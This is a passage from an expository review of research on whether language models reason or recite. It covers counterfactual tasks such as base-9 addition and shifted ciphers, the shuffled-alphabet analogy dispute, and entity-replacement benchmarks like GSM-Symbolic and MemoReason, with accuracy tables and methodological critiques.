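*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is the template for this kind of study. It treats a task as a function that maps an input to an output under a set of conditions, called a world. When the task is addition, the input is a pair of numbers, the output is their sum, and the world includes the number base. A counterfactual variant keeps the task and changes only the world. A model that has learned addition in general should do about equally well in both worlds, while a model that has learned only base-10 addition should do worse in the new world. The difference in accuracy is the familiarity gap.

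Base 9 has no digit for nine, so "10" means nine and "100" means eighty-one. The sum 27 + 62 works out as follows:

- In base 10, 7 + 2 is 9 and 2 + 6 is 8, so the answer is 89.
- In base 9, 7 + 2 is nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 1 + 2 + 6 is nine again, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six, which add up to eighty-one.

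Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks in this way. Besides addition, models had to run and write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They had to find the subject and verb in sentences with an altered word order, reason from premises that contradict common sense, and place objects on a map with the compass directions swapped or rotated. They also had to draw things upside down or sideways, find chords on a retuned guitar or ukulele, and name notes of well-known melodies in unusual keys. The last two tasks were judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped and playing the card game SET with one rule changed.

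The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2, all of which have long since been replaced. The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy on five tasks when the model was told to think step by step. The last column is explained below.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rules | Changed rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
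| Running programs | Lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a SET | Two numbers alike, one different | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logic problems | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The other models did worse than GPT-4 at addition in base 9. GPT-3.5 got 9.8 percent of the sums right, and Claude and PaLM 2 got less than 1 percent, although all three scored above 80 percent in base 10.

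The logic problems most resemble the belief-bias experiments, and their results agree. Models were more often right when the correct answer matched what they believed about the conclusion, and when more of the premises were true.

### Did the models understand the new rule?

A model might fail a changed task because it ignored or misread the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 28, for example, is 30. For the altered Python, they asked in one question what the program prints for item 4 of "qrstu". The answer is "t" if counting starts at 1 and "u" if it starts at 0.

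In the chess task, GPT-4 always passed the check by correctly stating where the knights and bishops now started, but it did little better than chance at judging whether openings were legal. It had understood the change but failed to apply it. GPT-3.5's results on running programs are harder to interpret because it passed only 25.9 percent of the checks. Its accuracy fell from 54.0 to 10.6 percent, but it may never have understood the new rule.

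Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check has limits. Finding item 4 of "qrstu" is a small programming task, so a model could understand the rule and still fail the check. Passing it shows only that the model can apply the rule once, with nothing else to keep track of. In a longer problem, the model must apply the rule at every step and could revert to the usual rule at any of them.

### Which changes do the least damage?

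GPT-4 did better on common variants than on rare ones. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 63.0 percent in base 16, compared with 23.4 percent in base 9 and 38.4 percent in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10, so accuracy here depended on how common the base is rather than how close it is to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", the most popular one.

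One change even improved a model's accuracy. PaLM 2 placed objects on the map correctly 84 percent of the time with the usual directions and 95 percent with north and south swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some graphics software has a vertical axis that points down.

Models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too, and longer sums were harder in every base. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests are still informative, and that reasoning and reciting can both contribute to the same answer. The map task was an exception. GPT-4 was the best model with the usual directions, at 98 percent, but when the map was rotated by 180 degrees it scored 9 percent and PaLM 2 scored 91 percent.

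Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums, in percent, with different numbers of examples.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

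With 16 examples, the gap vanished in base 8 but was still 11 to 13 points in the other three bases. A single example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these use letters as extra digits. In base 9, examples closed about four fifths of the gap without any change to the model, so most of the original gap was not a fixed limit on what GPT-4 could do.

### Does a gap show that the model has memorised the task?

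Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that models have learned procedures too specific to the usual version of the task. This explanation follows only if the two versions are equally hard, and they note that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

Wu and colleagues mention the objection that addition may be harder in base 9 because sums have more digits on average. If all two-digit numbers are equally likely, the answer has three digits 61 percent of the time in base 9 and 60 percent in base 10. The right-hand column requires a carry 44 percent of the time in base 9 and 45 percent in base 10. The example of 27 + 62, which has two carries in base 9 and none in base 10, is not typical. These differences are far too small to explain a gap of 60 points.

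The changed version of SET is harder than the original. In the usual game, three cards form a set if, for each feature, they are all alike or all different, so any two cards determine the third. For example, if one card shows two green open ovals and another shows one green solid diamond, the missing card must show three green striped squiggles. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the three cards must have the same number of shapes, so the missing card could show either one squiggle or two. The solver has to look for both, and some of GPT-4's 39-point drop could come from this added difficulty.

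Small differences in skill can also produce large gaps in accuracy on long problems. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did poorly on ordinary base-10 addition when the numbers were long enough. One common mistake was to carry when a column added up to 9, or not to carry when it added up to 10. The errors roughly fitted a simple formula. If a model gets each of these borderline columns wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p were 1 percent in a familiar base and 3 percent in an unfamiliar one, the model would get 98 and 94 percent of sums with 2 borderline columns right, a gap of 4 points. With 20 borderline columns, it would get 82 and 54 percent right, a gap of 28 points. A gap in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the difference in skill unless problem length is taken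 into account.

The changed task may also include all of the usual task plus an extra step. To name the fifth note of a melody in an unusual key, a model could first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, as musicians often do. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on this method may be a sign of overfitting, since a model that had learned the melody as a pattern of intervals would not need it. That is a fair point about how the model stores melodies, but a model that makes a mistake in transposing has still shown some ability to work in a new key.

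The opposite problem is that models may have already seen the unfamiliar version. People have written about chess with rearranged pieces and about arithmetic in other bases, so both are probably in the training data. The gap for a truly new rule could be larger than the one measured. This problem grows as researchers publish more tests of the same kind. For example, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses base-7 addition and multiplication simply as convenient test problems for reasoning models.

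Comparing two changed tasks gives better evidence that familiarity matters. Adding in base 8 is about as hard as adding in base 9, but without written steps, GPT-4's accuracy was 59 points higher in base 8. When it wrote out the steps, its base-8 accuracy fell from 82.3 to 60.2 percent. That drop would be odd if GPT-4 had been following a general method, though Wu and colleagues also suggest that telling a model to think step by step may make it overcomplicate easy problems.

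A model can do well on a familiar task without having memorised the answers. There are 81 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers in base 10, and GPT-4 got 83.4 percent of a sample right. It almost certainly had not seen most of them in training, so it must have learned some method of adding. In base 9, its accuracy on four-digit sums was 14.6 percent. These results fit a method that GPT-4 had learned in base 10 and could only partly adapt, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues call a "narrow, non-transferable" procedure than to recalling memorised answers.

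### Rare and common ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains why these ciphers are useful for separating the effects of familiarity and difficulty. Larger shifts take more steps to decode, but some are far more common than smaller ones. A shift of 13, for example, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers and puzzle solutions.

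In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared ciphers that shift each letter by 13 or 12 places. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, although it should be slightly harder if difficulty depends on the number of steps. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Given the same message encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

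The comparison is cleaner than the one between number bases, but it isn't perfect. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will decode the common 13-place cipher correctly but fail on the rare one.

McCoy and colleagues found similar differences in other tasks. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It translated English into the most common version of Pig Latin with 42 percent accuracy and into a rare version with 23 percent.

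They found a second effect, which depends on the answer rather than the task. GPT-4 decoded a cipher with 51 percent accuracy when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The apocalypse answer, for example, is a fluent sentence that has little to do with the coded message. This resembles belief bias in that the model favours a likely answer over the one that follows from the input, but a likely sequence of words need not be true.

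The same team retested some of these tasks on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent.

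Because scores this high can hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were less likely, it was better at decoding shifts of 13 than shifts of 12. It also produced far more reasoning tokens for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms, even where its accuracy was the same. The rare versions were still harder for the model, but it usually compensated by reasoning for longer.

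The answer's likelihood still clearly affected accuracy. In the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

The longest argument about what these gaps mean is over letter-string analogies, such as "If 'a b c d' becomes 'a b c e', what does 'i j k l' become?" Most people say "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

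Damian Hodel and Jevin West answered in *Response* (2023) by testing people and GPT-3 on puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, which was printed in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell did this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models.

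On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. On the hardest puzzles, people and models alike did badly whatever the alphabet, with people at 26 percent and GPT-4 at 20. In Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check, GPT-4 always named the next letter in a changed alphabet correctly, and it named the previous one correctly at least 97 percent of the time.

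Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to find each letter's position by counting, which language models were known to do badly. The failures could therefore reflect poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning.

In the alphabet that Hodel and West used, the 6th to 10th letters are b, f, z, t and n, and the 21st to 25th are p, d, i, c and s. If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", what does "p d i c" become? The first change replaces the last letter, t, with the next letter in this alphabet, n, so c should likewise become s, giving "p d i s".

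When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up these positions, and its accuracy rose to about the human level. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles when the letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart. The results on one type of puzzle support their explanation. Ten puzzles required GPT-4 to extend a sequence by two places. On nine of them, it didn't use code to find the size of the step, assumed it was one, and got the answer wrong. On the tenth, it used code and answered correctly.

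Lewis and Mitchell disagree that counting is necessary. To solve the puzzle above, a solver only needs to see that "n" follows "t" in this alphabet and "s" follows "c", not that "p" is the 21st letter. The comprehension check supports them, because GPT-4 could already find the next letter without code. They also point out that code helped less with sorting letters and repairing sequences.

The experiment with code doesn't isolate counting either. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only its answer in the version without code. They left out that instruction in the version with code, and GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning at length before answering. Writing out reasoning greatly improves performance on syllogisms, which involve no counting, so it could explain some of the improvement here. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of the reasoning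 from that of the code.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a weakness that counting letters can't explain, because the problems were grids of digits with a blank to fill in. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose slightly, from 72 to 77 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either. A model that continues text would naturally write its answer in the bottom right corner, so the drop may have more to do with the format than with analogies.

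Both sides also had to decide which answers to count as correct. Hodel and West's alphabet begins with x, y, l, k and w. If "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters into that order, but swapping the second and fourth letters fits equally well and gives a different answer for the next string. Webb and colleagues found that 46 percent of GPT-4's errors when using code followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39 percent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

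### How far have the gaps closed?

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the shuffled-alphabet test that Webb and colleagues used, with 600 puzzles at each spacing. The table shows the percentage correct, with GPT-4's earlier results for comparison.

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
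| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 66.7 | 50.0 |

People had scored 51.5 percent with letters two places apart. Four of the five newer models scored higher, apparently without running any code.

Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so their results only put an upper limit on the familiarity gap. No model can score more than 100 percent on the ordinary version, so GPT-5.4's gap is at most about 1 point at the first spacing and 3 at the second. GLM-5.3's gap could be as large as 70 points, or there could be none if it struggles just as much with the ordinary alphabet.

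Some of the low scores may be misleading because Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct and didn't check for valid alternatives. With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B was marked correct on only 3 percent of the puzzles that required it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Without this type of puzzle, its average would be about 75 percent. In 2024, GPT-4 with code was marked wrong on all ten puzzles of the same type, although every answer followed a valid alternative rule.

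The high scores also need checking, because the newer models may have seen the puzzles' alphabet in training. All the puzzles use the same shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023. Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a new alphabet and found almost no difference, but nobody seems to have run this test on GPT-5.4.

The newest models' success on the shuffled alphabet doesn't settle the dispute over older models. Models have also become better at counting, and either better counting or better analogies would raise scores. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent with high reasoning effort.

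Recent evidence on number bases is more limited and comes from a different task. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on ten number puzzles in various bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved every puzzle in every base. Ten puzzles are too few to rule out a small gap, but a gap as large as GPT-4's 60 points in base 9 would almost certainly have shown up.

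Smaller models can still do badly when the rules change. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. On problems with premises contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the one with 3 billion. Their written reasoning showed that they relied on prior knowledge instead of the stated premises.

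The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar rules has almost closed for at least one model on one shuffled alphabet. No one appears to have rerun Wu and colleagues' eleven tasks on the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap on retuned guitars, rotated maps and rearranged chess pieces is unknown.

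## What happens when only the names and numbers change?

Language models usually lose a few points of accuracy when researchers swap the names, dates and numbers in a problem for invented ones. In the most careful test so far, nine models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Their wrong answers seldom matched the real-world answer, so the models were not simply reciting facts. Part of the loss may come from swaps that made the problems harder or faulty.

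Entity replacement changes the names and numbers in a problem but keeps the rules the same, unlike the tests in the previous section. Suppose a passage says that a country regained its freedom in 1938 and formed a council in 1949, and a question asks how many years passed in between. The model has to subtract one year from the other, whether the country is France or the invented Velanthor. Different dates would change the answer but not the steps. A lower score on the invented version therefore can't be explained by a harder rule, as it could be with the changed game of SET. A model that works only from the passage should do equally well with real and invented details, unless the new numbers are harder to add or the new names harder to copy.

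### Templates for school mathematics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made this method well known. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers, which gave 5,000 new problems. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new problems than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating solutions from their training data.

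The strongest models' results hardly supported this. GPT-4o went from 95.0 to 94.9 percent, o1-mini rose from 93.0 to 94.5, and o1-preview fell from 96.0 to 92.7. The large drops were in small models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, which fell from 53.0 to 41.4 percent.

A reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new problems and one did better. Two of those four results are doubtful. The original table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b the same scores and standard deviations on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error.

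A real change in accuracy can still produce a non-significant result. With only 100 original problems, the score of a model that is right 90 percent of the time varies by about 3 points by chance, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. Most of the models' scores also moved in the same direction, and the reanalysis found weak evidence of an overall decline.

Larger numbers may explain some of the drop. In one template, the original problem has 14 bouncy balls in a tube, and the new versions have between 85 and 200. The reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's whole drop on the benchmark was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the same change made a difference of less than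 1 point.

This was a single template, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. They reran 20 of the open models, accounted for differences in difficulty between problems, and found a significant change in 8. In 4 of these, the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers. For 2 of the others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were repeating patterns learned in training.

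Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of the first reanalysis, but they reject those assumptions. They think a solver that understands a problem should get every version of it right. That standard doesn't allow for arithmetic mistakes, which people also make.

Some small models still score lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, including the three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters tested in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026). The problems are now too easy to show much about the strongest models, and longer texts are a better test.

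### How MemoReason works

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applied the template method to 100 passages, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota. Each passage has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three answer types.

The question types are extraction (finding a stated fact), arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inference. The answer types are correct answers that change after the swap, correct answers that stay the same, and answers missing from the passage, in which case the model should say so.

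For each passage, the researchers made ten versions with invented details, giving 1,200 questions about real passages and 12,000 about invented ones. Random replacement would have produced nonsense, so each template has rules. If a passage reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. A program picked numbers that satisfied all the rules for each passage.

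Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, which had to be pronounceable and, judging by web searches, belong to nobody. It also drafted the templates and questions. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours checking these drafts and had to intervene on almost half of the questions and answers. They also toned down descriptions that would reveal the real subject. For instance, calling an invented athlete the greatest sprinter would conflict with a model's knowledge of the real one.

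### How large is the gap?

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7 percentage points, comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on inference questions whose answers change. There are only 100 such questions about the real passages, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points. The table gives the results across all questions.

| Model | Real details (%) | Invented details (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
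|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 1.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.28 |
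| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 1.09 |

These averages combine questions that the swap affected very differently. On reasoning questions whose answers change, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and all nine drops were significant. On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. On questions where the correct response was that the passage didn't contain the answer, some models did better with invented details, perhaps because they had no remembered facts to use instead.

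The error ratio in the last column is the error rate with invented details divided by the error rate with real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 4.33 percent of the real questions (100 − 95.67) and 7.70 percent of the invented ones (100 − 92.30). The ratio is 1.78, so the model made 78 percent more errors when the details were invented. For someone who relies on a model being right nearly every time, that increase may matter more than the 3-point drop in accuracy.

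The ratio can also mislead, because the same gap produces a higher ratio in a more accurate model, which has fewer errors to divide by. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, for example, have almost identical gaps but ratios of 1.78 and 1.53. The denominator of Claude's ratio also comes from only 52 wrong answers out of 1,200, so the ratio's second decimal place means little.

The swap also helped on some questions. Of the questions Claude answered correctly with the real passage, it got 5.5 percent wrong with the matching invented one. Of those it answered correctly with the invented passage, it had gotten 2.1 percent wrong with the real one. Across all the questions, about 5.3 percent changed from right to wrong and 1.9 percent from wrong to right, which leaves the gap of 3.4 points.

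### Are the models just remembering the answers?

If a model ignored the passage and answered from memory even when the passage was invented, its wrong answers should often match the real-world ones. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for the questions whose answers change. Wrong answers matched the real-world answer only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time on reasoning questions and at most 1.0 percent on extraction questions.

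This test alone can't rule out recall. A model may need a familiar name to remember a fact, and the invented passages contain none. If so, the model could misread a real passage and still answer correctly from memory, but it couldn't do so with an invented one. It would then score lower on the invented passages, even though none of its errors there would be real-world answers.

The researchers therefore ran a second test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The models could now recall the old facts from the names, but only 2.0 to 3.2 percent of their wrong answers on reasoning questions matched those facts. Models rarely answered from memory when it contradicted the passage. Memory may still help them answer correctly when it agrees with the passage, which would fit the larger losses on questions whose answers depend on the replaced details.

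It is otherwise unclear how familiarity helps. The training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think is searchable, so the researchers could count how often each real name appears in it. Passages with more common names did not show larger gaps (correlation −0.10, not significant). The researchers also changed only the names or only the numbers in questions whose answers stay the same. Changing names significantly hurt OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, changing numbers significantly hurt Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and neither change alone significantly hurt OLMo-3-7B-Think.

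### Half-invented passages and more reasoning

Accuracy was lowest when half to four fifths of a passage's details were invented. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling as the remaining details were replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 95.67 percent to 91.88 percent with 80 percent of the details replaced, then recovered slightly to 92.30 percent when all of them were. Six of the seven models tested this way recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

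Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to a conflict between the text and the model's prior knowledge, since a half-invented passage makes false claims about real people and places. That would make the dip similar to belief bias, which involves the same conflict. But the recoveries are small, and the researchers have not shown that they are statistically significant.

In the main experiments, the researchers asked the models only for a short answer, so more reasoning might have closed the gap. They tested three levels of reasoning effort, but only with GPT-OSS-20B.

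| Reasoning effort | Real details (%) | Invented details (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Medium effort raised accuracy on both kinds of passage, and high effort lowered it, but not to its original level. The gap between the two kinds remained at all three effort levels, and its size did not differ significantly between them. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before answering, scored 12 to 15 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on reasoning questions, but its gap was no smaller.

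In the syllogism results, by contrast, writing out the steps removed most of the content effect. A model can spell out the logic of a syllogism and check it against the premises. But if familiar names help a model find and keep track of the right details in a long passage, extra reasoning may not make up for losing them. That explanation is untested, and so is the effect of more reasoning on the gap in the strongest models.

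### A medical exam with the right answer removed

A related test raises concerns about using models in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

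All six did worse on the changed version. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop and Llama-3.3-70B the largest.

| Model | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 5, then 11 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 3, then 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 13, then 39 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine is the same in both versions, so a model that works through the problem should do equally well on each. They take the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

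But the change also makes the questions harder. In the original, the solver only has to pick the option that looks best, whereas the changed version requires rejecting every remaining option, including any that would be reasonable if nothing better were available. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* used the same technique to test whether models can rule out wrong options.

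Suppose a doctor who judges a wrong option on its own recognises it as wrong 90 percent of the time. With three wrong options left, and independent judgements, the doctor would reject all three only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The same doctor could do much better on the original question, which only requires picking the best option. A drop of around 20 points could then occur without any memorised answers.

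The clinician's check also suggests that the change is not neutral. The clinician rejected "None of the other answers" as the correct choice in 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because one of the remaining options was defensible. Bedi and colleagues did not give the questions to a human comparison group, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would fall. The differences between models are more informative than the drops themselves, because all six faced the same added difficulty. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

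### Could odd names or faulty questions explain the gaps?

Invented names may be harder to process for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A common name is often a single token, while a model may have to read and write "Velanthor" as several, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. MemoReason's extraction questions, which only asked models to find a detail and repeat it, provide some support for this. All nine models scored lower when that detail was invented, by 1.9 to 9.3 points. When the answer stayed the same, they lost at most 3.3 points.

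*A2RBench* (2026) measures a similar drop in performance when familiar symbols in abstract puzzles are replaced with others, and interprets it as a sign that models have an illusion of understanding. The same drop could occur if models have trouble reading or writing the new symbols. Building invented names from common words could separate these explanations, since a town called Applebridge is as unknown as one called Velanthor but its name is easier to read and write.

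The other concern is faulty questions, which seem to have distorted one well-known result. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to their problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added remark is that five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 percent to 63.1 percent on problems with such remarks.

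The researchers did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 problems with added remarks, and GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 again did much worse on them. But when GPT-5.5 checked the remarks, it judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One rejected remark said a review had found that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which a sensible solver might well take into account. On the 117 problems that passed, scores fell by at most 2 points, and the drop was not significant.

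The check is itself flawed, because a language model may call a remark ambiguous for the same reason that the remark misleads other models. The filter could therefore have removed problems that exposed a real weakness. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the checking, it kept about three times as many problems and the drop still disappeared, but it may share the same weaknesses.

MemoReason had much more human checking, but one audit still found 15 faulty questions, about 1.4 percent of the set at the time. Tighidet and colleagues corrected them before release. A fault matters most if it affects only the invented versions, as when a missing rule lets two dates contradict each other. Such faults would lower most models' scores by a similar number of points, and six of the nine gaps do lie between 2.7 and 3.4. Real sensitivity to unfamiliar details could produce the same pattern. If different models and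 careful human readers all fail on the same few invented passages, the passages are probably at fault.

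## Do content effects show that a model cannot reason?

Content effects show that subject matter influences a model's answers, not that the model cannot reason. A model can have a procedure that works on any subject and still be influenced by the content. People show the same effects, and models that write out their steps often solve problems they get wrong when they answer in one word. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, which they could not have done by reciting known answers. Those proofs don't show that the same systems would judge every syllogism without bias, though.

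### The sceptical argument

The argument from content effects to an inability to reason has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Abstract reasoning is independent of content.
2. The model's accuracy depends on content.
3. So the model does not reason abstractly.

Lampinen and colleagues explain the thinking behind premise 1. "X is bigger than Y" implies that Y is smaller than X for any X and Y, so anyone who has grasped the inference should be able to apply it in every case.

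But "independent of content" can mean either that the procedure is general, with the same steps whatever the terms stand for, or that the success rate is the same for every subject. On the first reading, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something else can disrupt a general procedure. A calculator with a sticky 7 key adds by a general method and still does worse on sums that contain a 7. On the second, the conclusion follows but only restates premise 2.

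Premise 2 is true of many models, but only under particular conditions. For example, Qwen3-14B's content effect almost disappeared when the model wrote out its steps. If the argument worked, the same model would be able to reason abstractly under one prompt but not another. On short syllogisms, the premise is barely true of the four best models in the tests by Poddar and colleagues.

### Would people pass the same test?

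People also fail to meet the standard in premise 1, even when they have mathematical training. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved Wason's card task with arbitrary content less than half the time. Mathematicians reason abstractly for a living, so failing this task can't show that someone is unable to reason abstractly.

A sceptic could reply that people don't reason abstractly either. Some cognitive scientists do think that human inference grows out of learned meanings rather than rules for manipulating symbols. That position is coherent, but if it is right, content effects don't distinguish models from people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability.

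The comparison with people shows that premise 1 sets too strict a standard for reasoning, but it doesn't show that models meet a weaker one. Similar biases can also have different causes, and people and models made different mistakes on the card task.

### Competence and performance

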